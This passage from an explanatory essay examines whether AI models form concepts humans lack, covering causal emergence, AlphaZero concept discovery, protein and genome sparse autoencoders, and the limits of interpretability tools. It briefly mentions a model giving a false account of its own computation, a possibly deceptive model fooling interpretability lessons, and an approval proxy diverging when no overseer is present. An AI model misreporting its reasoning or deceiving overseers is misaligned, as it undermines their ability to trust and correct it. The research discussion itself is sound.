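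A reader objected that the AI would need human concepts to hold a conversation or pass a physics exam. Wentworth, who said he was playing devil's advocate, answered that it could simulate the effects of every sound its speaker might make and choose the one that would produce the desired result. In an exam, it could simulate the grader. The reader then asked why it would matter whether the AI had human concepts if it could do everything someone with them could do.

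Another participant replied that it would matter once the AI had no overseer to predict. If developers train an AI to do what a human overseer would approve of, it can predict the overseer's actual reactions while the overseer is present. When it acts alone, there is no reaction to predict, so it has to rely on whatever internal stand-in for approval it learned. If that stand-in is defined in terms of quantum fields, it might match a person's approval in every training example and differ from it elsewhere. Another reply was that an AI trained on vast amounts of English would have translated between its own variables and English so often that the translation should be good. That practice would make a sound translation more likely, but wouldn't guarantee one in situations unlike those in training.

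### What a finer description costs

One participant also remarked that such a simulation is computationally intractable. Storing the positions and velocities of the $10^{22}$ particles in a litre of gas at a single moment would take about 480 billion terabytes, at six eight-byte numbers per particle. The quantum description can be far larger. An exact description of just 300 particles with two possible states each can require $2^{300}$ numbers, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Physicists can approximate many quantum systems with much less computation by leaving out detail that hardly affects the answer.

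A predictor would also have to measure all this detail. When gas molecules collide, tiny errors in their measured positions grow rapidly. Even a perfect simulator would soon get the positions wrong if it started from imperfect measurements, though the temperature would remain easy to predict.

The benefit of more detail depends on the question. If $C$ is a coarse description, $X$ the detailed state behind it and $Y$ the outcome of interest, the detail adds

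$$I(Y; X \mid C)$$

bits of information about the outcome. For someone who knows whether most of the switches are on, the full setting adds nothing about the lamp and 0.81 bits about the buzzer. A finer variable pays if this gain is worth more than the cost of measuring it, storing it and computing with it.

### Can a coarse description carry more information?

In 2013, Erik Hoel and colleagues argued that a coarse description of a system can carry *more* causal information than a detailed one. They call this *causal emergence*. Their measure, *effective information*, is the number of bits a system's next state carries about its present state when an experimenter sets the present state at random, with every state equally likely.

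Take a system with four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, it moves to one of those three with equal probability. From state 4, it always stays put. If the experimenter chooses each state a quarter of the time, the next state is also equally likely to be any of the four, so its uncertainty is 2 bits. Some of that uncertainty remains even when one knows the present state. In three cases out of four, the next state is a random choice among three, which is worth $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. The effective information is therefore

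$$2 - \tfrac{3}{4}\log_2 3 \approx 0.81 \text{ bits}.$$

If we merge states 1, 2 and 3 into a single state A and call state 4 B, each of the two always leads to itself. If the experimenter chooses each half of the time, the next state identifies the present one exactly, so the effective information is 1 bit and the coarse description is better by this measure.

The usual objection is that the two calculations describe different experiments. Choosing evenly among four states produces A three quarters of the time, while choosing evenly between A and B produces it half of the time. If the experimenter uses the same distribution for both descriptions, the advantage disappears:

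| How often the experimenter sets each state | Four states | Two-state summary |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 a quarter of the time each | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 4 half of the time, and 1, 2 and 3 a sixth each | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The claim of emergence compares the top left entry with the bottom right one. In general, for any fixed distribution of interventions, a summary can't carry more information than the details it is computed from, by the data processing inequality. Hoel later argued that choosing a scale is like choosing a code that makes good use of a noisy channel. That is a reasonable defence of the summary as a tool, but it doesn't give the summary any causal power that the detailed system lacks.

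More importantly for a predictor, merging the three states did not reduce predictive accuracy, because all three lead to the same futures with the same probabilities. Merging them would reduce accuracy if state 2 sometimes led to state 4.

### Where greater capability would change the concepts

More capable models can handle more variables, so they should draw distinctions that are too detailed for people to use. They are most likely to do this where a small difference has large and lasting effects. A change to one letter of the gene for haemoglobin causes sickle cell disease, and one wrong character can crash a program. Such details don't average out the way the motions of molecules do in a gas's temperature or individual behaviour does in a crowd. A model that could track thousands of these details at once would benefit from doing so, whereas people have to wait until someone finds the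 one that matters.

People usually keep a concept after refining it. Doctors who know about a mutation that causes anaemia still talk about anaemia, because its many causes have similar effects. A more capable model would have the same reason to keep the coarser variable alongside the finer one.

Working in full detail takes a lot of computation, which favours summaries, but not human ones in particular. According to Finzi and colleagues, networks learned shortcuts for cellular automata, but these needn't be shortcuts a person would think of. People choose summaries that they can perceive, remember and put into words. A model has different limits, so it may easily use a weighted combination of 200 measurements that no one could remember, yet have difficulty tracking something a child can see.

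The model's task would also matter. As long as a model predicts human text, it needs human concepts, even if they help little with predicting anything else. A system trained mainly to run a chemical plant, with rewards from sensors, would need them less. It would still need something like temperature, because reaction rates depend on it, but it would need the concept of a chair only if people kept mentioning chairs in what they wrote to it.

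## Can interpretability read concepts that humans do not have?

If a capable model came to rely on a weighted combination of 200 measurements that nobody could remember, researchers couldn't find it with a probe, because they would have to name the property first. It is easier to show that a concept is new if the model didn't learn from human descriptions. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and other networks learned from protein and genome sequences, which don't include descriptions of what any part of the molecule does.

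### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the representations that AlphaZero developed on its own. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025; first version 2023) looked for concepts that only AlphaZero has.

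AlphaZero chooses its moves with a neural network and a *tree search*, which explores possible continuations and compares them. Schut and colleagues started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. The best move in such a position probably depends on something AlphaZero learned late in training. For each position they took the continuation that the search preferred and several worse ones, and recorded the network's activations along each. They then looked for a vector $v$ with

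$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every step } t,$$

where $z_t^{+}$ is the activation vector after $t$ moves of the preferred continuation and $z_t^{-}$ is the one after $t$ moves of a worse continuation. If a plan works by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality points the other way. Many vectors can satisfy these conditions, so the method picks the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which makes most of them zero. (A vector of all zeros satisfies the conditions trivially and has to be excluded.) Nobody has to say what the concept is.

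A vector found this way may fit only one position, or it may stand for something every chess player knows. Schut and colleagues therefore filtered the vectors, first keeping only concepts that another network could learn. For each concept, they collected other positions that satisfied the same inequalities, trained a "student" network on some of them, and tested it on the rest. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the best moves. Students that learned from these examples improved much more than students that learned from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

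The other filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues fed AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the same network and compared the activations. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions and those from the grandmasters' games spanned 7,857. They kept a concept only if directions from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct its vector more accurately than the same number of directions from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

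The novelty filter compares what people play with what AlphaZero plays, but what people play is only a rough guide to what they know. A grandmaster might understand an idea but avoid it because a simpler plan is more likely to beat a tired opponent. Schut and colleagues note that people play to beat a particular opponent, while AlphaZero learned to play optimally.

### Teaching four grandmasters

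Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and finally solved new ones. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. The researchers never named or described the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

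| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, for which Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12. But if each change is a whole number of puzzles, those counts and that average require a standard error across concepts of at least about 0.32, so the estimate is less precise than the reported error suggests.

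Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because it had so few players. They also note that the puzzles varied in difficulty and that the lessons may have primed the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general. A control group could have tested for this priming. The researchers ran a control with student networks, comparing those that learned from a concept's examples with others that learned from random positions, but not with people.

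One of the puzzles shows what a new chess concept can look like. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. A few moves later, White gave up the queen, which players usually count as nine points, for a knight and a bishop, which they count as six together. White still stood better because the pawn advance had weakened the defence of Black's king. Without that advance, White would have been losing. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of four after it.

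The point count gives the trade the same value with or without the advanced pawn. AlphaZero's plan depends on the difference, so in this respect it has finer causal grain than the point count. But strong players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, and Schut and colleagues think AlphaZero mostly combines familiar ideas in ways that go against human principles.

### Proteins and genomes

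A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns to predict missing letters in these strings. Representing what each part of the protein does helps the model predict them accurately, because evolution eliminates some changes at a site that binds another molecule but not others.

*InterPLM* (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on a small version of the protein model ESM-2, which has six layers of 320 neurons each. The autoencoders expanded each layer into more than 10,000 features. Far more features than neurons corresponded to known biological concepts, such as binding sites and structural motifs. Changing a feature at some amino acids changed the model's predictions at others in interpretable ways. The researchers also used the features to suggest annotations missing from protein databases. If a feature for some binding site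 is active in a protein that nobody has annotated, the protein may have that site too, which would extend an existing concept to a new case.

Researchers have found similar features in models of DNA. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) describes Evo 2 as a large, openly available model of DNA from across the tree of life. Its developers' sparse autoencoder recovered the boundaries between introns and exons, according to *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025). Introns are stretches of a gene that the cell cuts out before it makes a protein, and exons are the stretches it keeps. The DNA string has no labels marking where the cuts go. Goodfire, a company that took part in this work, says on its *Life Sciences* page that Evo 2's activations also arrange species in a way that reflects the tree of life.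 In much smaller models, Guan, He and Zhang found features for the short DNA patterns where proteins called transcription factors attach to switch genes on or off (*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, 2025).

Biologists learned about introns and binding sites from experiments, so a feature that matches one of them is good evidence that the model found something real, but people already had the concept. New concepts would have to come from the features that match nothing. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) catalogued more than 107,000 features from Geneformer and scGPT, two models of gene activity in single cells. Between 29% and 59% of the features matched an entry in at least one of five biological databases, which leaves at least 41% without a match.

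An unmatched feature could represent unknown biology, known biology missing from the databases, or a quirk of how a laboratory prepared its samples. It might also be a product of the autoencoder. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (2026) warns that individual features often split one biological signal or merge several, and that researchers usually interpret them from indirect evidence, such as overlap with existing annotations. *Genome-Factory* (2025), a software library that includes a sparse autoencoder for genome models, presents the autoencoder as an initial step, not a validated tool for discovery. To confirm an unmatched feature, biologists would have to make a prediction from it and test that prediction experimentally, for instance by altering the amino acids where the feature is active and measuring which functions the protein loses.

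Automatic labelling can hide features that have no human counterpart, because a procedure that always produces a label can't reveal that one is missing. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that a group of GPT-5 agents described all 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder on the protein model ESMC. The agents sorted the features into 14 categories, including 3,096 structural motifs and 2,984 binding sites for other molecules. These descriptions may be accurate, but the fact that every feature received one doesn't show that every feature has a human counterpart.

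Even features that match a database may not capture causes. Genes that are often active together can share a cause without one controlling the other. Kendiukhov found that the features reflected which genes are active together much better than which genes control which. Even when he used data from several tissues, he found the expected signs of control for only 5 of 48 transcription factors.

### A possible marker for Alzheimer's disease

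One attempt to learn new biology from a model's internals used Pleiades, a model with seven billion parameters. The company Prima Mente trained it on human DNA and on the chemical marks that methylation leaves on DNA. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood, and the company used the model's activations to classify blood samples from 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's disease.

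Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reports that nine features from a sparse autoencoder accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and that all nine were strongly correlated with the length of the DNA fragments. The paper describes this as a surprise because previous research had linked Alzheimer's to changes in methylation. Goodfire then built a much simpler classifier that used only fragment lengths, with 11 measurements chosen from 2,478 candidates, and tested it on 25 people from a different study.

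A classifier's score is how often it ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person, and guessing scores 0.5. Fragment lengths scored 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.95), and methylation scored 0.55 (0.29 to 0.79). These intervals overlap widely, so 25 people are too few to establish that fragment length is the better marker. Combining both with estimates of which cells the fragments came from raised the score to 0.84. The combined classifier scored only 0.51 on people with Parkinson's disease, which suggests that it doesn't simply detect any brain disease.

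On its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. This claim is premature. The test used new patients, but the companies that developed the method also reported the results, so it isn't an independent replication. Goodfire cautions that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease, and says larger tests are under way. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reported that fragment patterns can serve as a new kind of marker for Alzheimer's and that Prima Mente is running longer-term studies.

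Fragment length is also a familiar variable, which researchers already use to detect cancer early. Only its link to Alzheimer's would be new. Examining the model's internals helped researchers choose this hypothesis from a huge number of possible ones, and such help would be valuable even if no model ever formed a concept that people lack.

### Pinning down a feature without a name

Researchers can test a feature that they have no name for. Suppose a network has learned to predict the lamp and the buzzer from the three switches, and the researchers studying it have only the concept of a majority. They find a feature that is active for 110 and 111 and inactive for 011, 001 and 000. The feature can't represent a majority, because it is inactive for 011, which is also a majority. It could still represent that switches 1 and 2 are both on, or only that switch 1 is on. The researchers can tell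 which of these is right by testing 100, which activates the feature only if switch 1 is enough.

The researchers can then turn the feature up while the network reads 011. If the network now predicts that the buzzer will sound and still predicts that the lamp will be lit, they know what the feature does in the network. Finally, they can show someone the feature's activity for a few settings and ask them to predict it for new settings. Someone who can do this reliably has learned the concept, whatever they call it.

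None of these checks is enough alone. Several rules can fit the same examples, as they did before the researchers tried 100. Altering a feature may change the output for reasons unrelated to what normally activates it. People may do well on a prediction test because practice helps with any feature, so a control group should study examples of a different feature. Even a feature that passes every check may track something that matters only inside the network. For example, a protein feature might predict the model's output perfectly but be unrelated to what the protein does in a cell, so biologists have to test the protein as well.

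### What people understand and what they could learn

The grandmasters' improvement suggests that a concept can be missing from human knowledge and still be learnable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make this distinction with sets. If $C_M$ contains the concepts a model can use and $C_H$ those that a person understands, then

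$$C_M \setminus C_H$$

contains the ones that only the model has. People could learn some of these with effort, a good translation or a better explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the rest *alien concepts*, because no explanation would make them comprehensible to people. A concept can therefore be *human-understandable* before it is *human-understood*.

The *Principle of Explanatory Optimism* holds that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems. A weaker version replaces "everything" with "most". Its proponents argue that mechanistic interpretability depends on at least the weaker version, but they offer it as a conjecture and don't argue that it is true.

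Because the principle allows people plenty of time and aids such as external memory, a lot depends on what counts as understanding. With enough paper, someone could work through every multiplication in a network and predict its output exactly, but nobody would say that this person understood the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, since a good explanation is much shorter than what it explains, but they add that compression isn't enough, because a zip file doesn't help anyone understand the original. They leave the exact boundary of understanding to future work, and a weighted sum of 200 measurements is close to it. The sum fits on a page, and anyone with a spreadsheet can calculate it, but they may never see why those weights work.

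We can't tell from the AlphaZero study how many alien concepts there are. Schut and colleagues discarded any concept that a student network couldn't learn from examples, which may well have removed the ones hardest for people. The two concepts on which scores fell are weak evidence too, because each had only four puzzles per stage. Whether people can understand a concept also depends on who they are. Schut and colleagues chose world champions because they suspected that only experts at the limit of human knowledge could learn from AlphaZero's examples.

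The answer also depends on how much detail an explanation needs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi repeat Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". For example, a grandmaster might grasp a concept well enough to find better moves without being able to predict AlphaZero's activations.

### Models that teach

The grandmasters had to learn from AlphaZero's moves because AlphaZero can't talk. Language models can, so Been Kim, who also worked on the chess study, and colleagues propose in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt et al., 2025) that a model should teach people its concepts in a long conversation. The model would keep track of what its student knows and finds confusing, and would offer help without waiting for the right question. Kim and colleagues call this *agentic interpretability*.

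They imagine a version of AlphaZero, built on a language model, that teaches a chess player. It might detect that the player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvres, and choose puzzles to suit. It could also give one of its own concepts a new name, such as "super_chess_37", so that it and the player could discuss it. This idea draws on work by Hewitt and others that adds new words to a model's vocabulary. For example, a new word can stand for what the model treats as a good answer, which may differ slightly from what people mean by "good".

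A new word would help with a problem Schut and colleagues ran into, which is that describing a new concept in existing words makes it sound like an old one. But a model could give a plausible lesson about a concept it doesn't use, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried the one when it hadn't. The student should therefore be able to predict when the relevant feature is active or what the model will choose later, as well as follow the lesson.

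Kim and colleagues accept that their approach relies on a cooperative model and may miss important behaviour if a model is deceptive. They expect direct inspection of a model's internals to be better suited to high-stakes safety work. They also suggest combining the two approaches in "open-model surgery", where researchers alter a model's internals while asking it to explain the effects. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with what the researchers could see. Evaluation is difficult even with an honest model, because lessons vary with each student's replies.

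### Carrying the method over to language models

The forum post *Unsupervised Methods for Concept Discovery in AlphaZero* connects the chess study with Collin Burns's argument that methods for finding concepts without human labels should keep working on systems that outperform people. Parts of the chess method would carry over to language models quite directly. In AlphaZero, tree search supplies the better and worse continuations to compare. In a language model, training on checked outcomes produces successful and failed attempts at the same problem, which could be compared instead. Researchers could look for a direction in the model's activations that separates them, collect other problems where the same direction matters, and test whether a weaker model learns more from those than from random problems.

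The novelty filter would be harder to adapt to language models. AlphaZero learned nothing from human games, so the researchers could compare human games with AlphaZero's own. A language model learned from human text, and its activations on that text already reflect most of what it knows. Researchers could compare those activations with the ones on chains of thought the model writes after outcome training, but a direction that appears only in the chains of thought might represent a writing habit, such as how the model lays out its working, rather than a new concept.

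For much of what people write about, there is also nothing to measure. Suppose a feature in a language model is active for some customers' complaints but not others, and turning it up makes the model's replies more cautious. People might even learn to predict which complaints activate it. The feature could still reflect either a real, unnoticed difference between customers or just a difference in how they write. To find out, researchers would need a fact from outside the complaints, such as which customers later cancelled their contracts. If the feature predicted cancellations better than every variable the company already records, it would probably be tracking something real. The company could then try treating the customers whose complaints activate it differently, to see whether that changed how many left.

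Language models also learn from program code, molecules written as strings, and protein sequences. An unfamiliar feature is much easier to check in these domains than one about complaints, because researchers can run the program or do the experiment. They could start with proteins, where they already have measured annotations and can compare a general language model's features with those of a specialised protein model.

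## What could interpretability tools miss?

Suppose a language model represents a finer cause than people have a concept for. In the room with three switches, its activations would contain one direction for "majority on" and another for "switch 1 on", and it would use the switch 1 direction to predict the buzzer. If the researchers studying the model think only about majorities, each of their tools could give a clean result without revealing that the model uses switch 1.

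### Probes find what people label

Someone has to name the property a probe will detect before training it, so these researchers would train theirs to read the majority direction. Even a perfect score would not show what else the activations contain.

In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) make the same point about probing in general, noting that the concepts researchers probed for came mostly from linguistics. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how researchers built a rich catalogue of the information in networks' activations between 2016 and 2019. Typical entries were syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length, all of which people had named before looking inside a network.

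A probe's errors can reveal more than its correct answers. Suppose the network represented switch 1 but not the majority. A probe for the majority would then be right about 75% of the time, and all its errors would fall on 011 and 100. Someone who looked only at the score would conclude that the network represents the majority imperfectly, but checking which inputs the probe got wrong might show that its answers match switch 1.

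### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

An SAE needs no labels. In the standard design, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|\right],$$

where $\hat a$ is the SAE's reconstruction of the activation vector $a$, the $f_i$ are its coefficients, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the reconstruction error on the left and the sparsity penalty on the right. The formula doesn't mention human concepts, which is why an SAE might find unfamiliar ones. It also doesn't mention what the network does with its activations, and this causes trouble.

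Suppose the directions for "majority on" and "switch 1 on" are perpendicular and have length 1. The setting 011 activates only the majority direction, 100 activates only the switch 1 direction, and 110, 101 and 111 activate both. An SAE with a dictionary of two directions can learn exactly these two and reconstruct every setting. When both are active, their coefficients add up to 2.

If the dictionary has room for a third direction, the SAE can add the diagonal between the other two. The settings 110, 101 and 111 then need only one coefficient each, of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The reconstruction is still perfect, and the average sum of coefficients over all eight settings falls from 1 to 0.78. So training favours a dictionary with one feature for 011, one for 100, and one for a majority that includes switch 1. No single feature is active in all four settings where switch 1 is on, although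 the network has a variable that is.

*Feature splitting* is when a larger dictionary divides one broad feature into several narrow ones, and *feature absorption* is when a narrow feature takes over some of a broad feature's cases, leaving gaps in it. In a well-known example of splitting from Anthropic in 2023, a small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, while a larger dictionary had three. One responded more to letters and another to digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they noticed that the strings it responded to decoded into ordinary text. The SAE had separated strings that the researchers had lumped together, and they could check the distinction by decoding them, but most unfamiliar features have no such easy check.

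An SAE's features also depend on the random numbers that its training starts from. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a large improvement in the stability of SAE codes, but describes them as still far from perfectly stable in realistic settings. It attributes the remaining gap largely to the difficulty of optimisation, though the SAEs may also be too small. If an unfamiliar feature appears in only one of five SAEs, researchers have good reason to treat it as an accident of training, but discarding all such features could remove a real variable along with many artefacts.

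### What the reconstruction leaves out

The usual measure of an SAE's accuracy is *explained variance*, the share of the variation in the activations that its reconstruction captures. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports an explained variance of about 85% for SAEs trained on the small open model Gemma-2-2B.

An SAE could explain much more of the variance and still miss a causally important variable, because variance depends on a signal's size, not its effect. If the majority direction were ten times as long as the switch 1 direction and each switch were set by a coin toss, switch 1 would account for only about 1% of the variance. An SAE that ignored switch 1 would explain the other 99%, but anyone relying on its features to predict the buzzer would be wrong a quarter of the time.

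The part of a model's activations that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) leaves unexplained has structure. Engels and Smith (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear function of the original activations could predict about half of an SAE's error vector and more than 90% of the error's size. The rest, which they call *nonlinear* error, appears to be different in kind. It contains fewer unlearned features, and new SAEs trained on it do worse. It still causes a proportional share of the drop in the model's performance when researchers replace the activations with the SAE's reconstruction. A larger SAE may therefore recover some of what is missing, but probably not all.

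Nobody has a list of the true features in real activations to compare with an SAE's dictionary, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all the directions were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions (one found 3 of the 3,200). The fourth design, TopK, which strictly limits how many features can be active on each input, found 99.9% of them.

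The researchers then made some directions much rarer than others, as seems to be the case for features of real text. The most common was active on about one input in 16, and the rarest on about one in 300,000. All four designs now explained 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the directions and the others found between 7% and 9%. Nearly all the directions they found were common ones.

This bias towards common features is a serious problem when looking for fine distinctions that matter only in rare situations, because an SAE could leave one out even if the model has learned it. Training the SAE on text where the distinction comes up more often should help. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs on text from a single domain and found that they explained about 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope, a general-purpose set of SAEs for the same models. But to use this approach, researchers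 first have to guess which domain to look in.

### How features get their names

A person or a language model names a feature by reading the passages where the feature is most active and writing a short description, such as "legal clauses". Researchers can test the description by giving it to another language model, which predicts how active the feature will be on each token of new text. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

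In 2023, Steven Bills and others used GPT-4 to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL in this way. According to Feldhus and Kopf, only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect score. These were neurons, not SAE features, and many of them mix several functions. A low score can also result from a careless description, a poor predictor, or a neuron that responds to something definite that has no short description in English. The score doesn't distinguish between these causes, so a researcher who keeps only the high-scoring neurons discards any unfamiliar concepts along with the neurons that mix several functions.

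Giving an unfamiliar feature a familiar name is probably worse. Suppose an SAE finds a feature for switch 1, and the passages where it is most active describe the settings 110, 101 and 111. A describer who sees these passages will write "most of the switches are on". This description is right for six of the eight settings. If 011 and 100 together come up in only one passage in a hundred, it is right 99% of the time on ordinary text, so the feature is catalogued under the wrong name with an excellent score. Finding the mistake requires choosing passages for which "most of the switches are on" and alternative descriptions predict different activations.

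Feldhus and Kopf report in their survey that descriptions written by language models are often too broad and vary with the prompt and the model that writes them. They also come close to assuming confinement when they say that a model probably can't represent a concept absent from its training data, so descriptions can't go beyond the concepts in the data either. That is too strong if "absent" means that the data has no word for the concept, since Jerpelea's transformer formed a variable for which its training text had no word. A describer who accepts the assumption will also tend to settle for the nearest familiar concept.

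*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) describes a related bias in how researchers choose their methods. They typically show that a method highlights the parts of a picture that a person would look at, and treat this as evidence that the method works. They then develop the methods that produce such results, and so fit the explanations to human intuition. Similarly, SAE designs that produce more nameable features will look better, whether or not they are closer to what the network computes.

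They also give reasons to doubt that networks learn human concepts. People share concepts partly because they need to communicate, but nothing in an image classifier's training requires communication. Removing a neuron that seems to represent wings often makes little difference to how a network classifies birds. These are good reasons for caution about image classifiers, but they apply less well to language models. A language model learns from the communication that shaped our concepts. The variables that researchers have found in Claude are also directions across many neurons rather than single neurons, and their effects match their descriptions.

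### Familiar features in random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether finding features with familiar names shows that a network has learned familiar concepts. They took Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained parameters with random numbers, which left networks that had learned nothing. They then trained SAEs on the activations that ordinary text produced in the trained and the random models, and had Llama 3.1 describe a sample of 100 features from each SAE.

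In many cases, especially with the larger models, descriptions of features from the random networks scored about as well as those of features from the trained ones. Scores fell almost to chance only in a control where the researchers replaced each token's input vector with fresh noise every time the token occurred.

The random-network control suggests that the familiar features come partly from the text that researchers feed to the network. A random network still turns each word into a consistent pattern of activations. Because most words are rare, an SAE can pick out their patterns, and a describer can correctly report that a feature responds to a certain word. A catalogue full of human concepts is therefore partly a record of what people write about, and it would look much the same if the network had no concepts of its own.

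Heap and colleagues found a difference that the scores did not capture. In trained models, features from later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, whereas features in random models responded to only one or a few tokens at every layer. The researchers also cite work on chess in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. They conclude that the standard scores are inadequate on their own and recommend routinely using random networks for comparison.

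Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE and left the language model intact. In one version they fixed the dictionary's directions at random values, and in another they fixed the patterns that activate each feature. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the directions could move only a limited distance from their random starting points. These versions came close to fully trained SAEs on all four standard tests:

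| Test | Partly random SAE | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well descriptions fit the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These SAEs weren't entirely random, however. A soft-frozen direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). It could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that starting point, while two random directions in a space as large as Gemma's typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. So a soft-frozen SAE could learn a good deal. When the directions were fixed, training could still determine when each one was active. The results show that good scores aren't enough to show that an SAE's features are real,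 but a fully trained SAE may still have found real ones.

*Position* (2025) argues that SAEs are still powerful for discovering unfamiliar concepts, such as unknown factors that predict health outcomes. It accepts that simpler methods do better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, and says the negative results on SAEs come almost entirely from such tasks. The distinction is fair, because nobody can train a probe for a concept they haven't thought of. But the evidence for a discovered factor then has to come from the health outcomes rather than the SAE's scores.

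### Many explanations of one behaviour

Researchers can catalogue features, or they can look for a *circuit*, a part of the network that reproduces some behaviour by itself, and work out what each component does. If only one explanation fitted, this would show which variables the network uses. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one does, using networks small enough to try every possibility.

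Their first example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, or whether two inputs differ. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. These circuits had a total of 45,543 consistent interpretations in terms of logical operations such as AND and OR, an average of 535.8 per circuit. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where interventions gave the results that each algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

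Two explanations of the same network can differ in how finely they describe what it represents. Suppose a network computes whether two switches differ. It might work out whether at least one is on and whether both are on, which amounts to counting the switches that are on and treats 10 and 01 alike. Or it might work out whether only switch 1 is on and whether only switch 2 is on, which separates 10 from 01. If both explanations pass every test, the tests can't settle how finely the network represents the switches. A researcher who thinks in terms of counts will find counts and have no reason to look for the finer distinction.

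The problem grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when they trained a network on several logical functions at once, although the change was not significant beyond four functions. That is mildly encouraging for language models, which have to do many things with the same components. But nobody can list every explanation of a language model's behaviour, and Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale needs to show why. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

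They also consider whether an explanation of a network has to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. If people want an explanation only to predict or control a network, several may work equally well. That is reasonable for engineering, but it doesn't help settle whether models are confined to their training data's level of description, which depends on the distinctions the network itself makes.

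Circuits in larger models also depend on the examples that researchers use to find them. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reviews evidence that replacing examples of a concept with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. With one popular method for transformers, paraphrasing the prompts was enough to do this. The paper develops circuits with guaranteed stability. This makes them easier to trust, but it doesn't guarantee that researchers have interpreted them at the right level of description.

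### When a map can find any algorithm

Causal abstraction ought to be stricter, because it tests an algorithm by swapping activations between runs. Since the algorithm's variables may not line up with individual neurons, the researcher first needs a map $\phi$ that re-expresses the activations in better coordinates. An intervention then has the form

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{swap}(\phi(h), \phi(h_s))\big),$$

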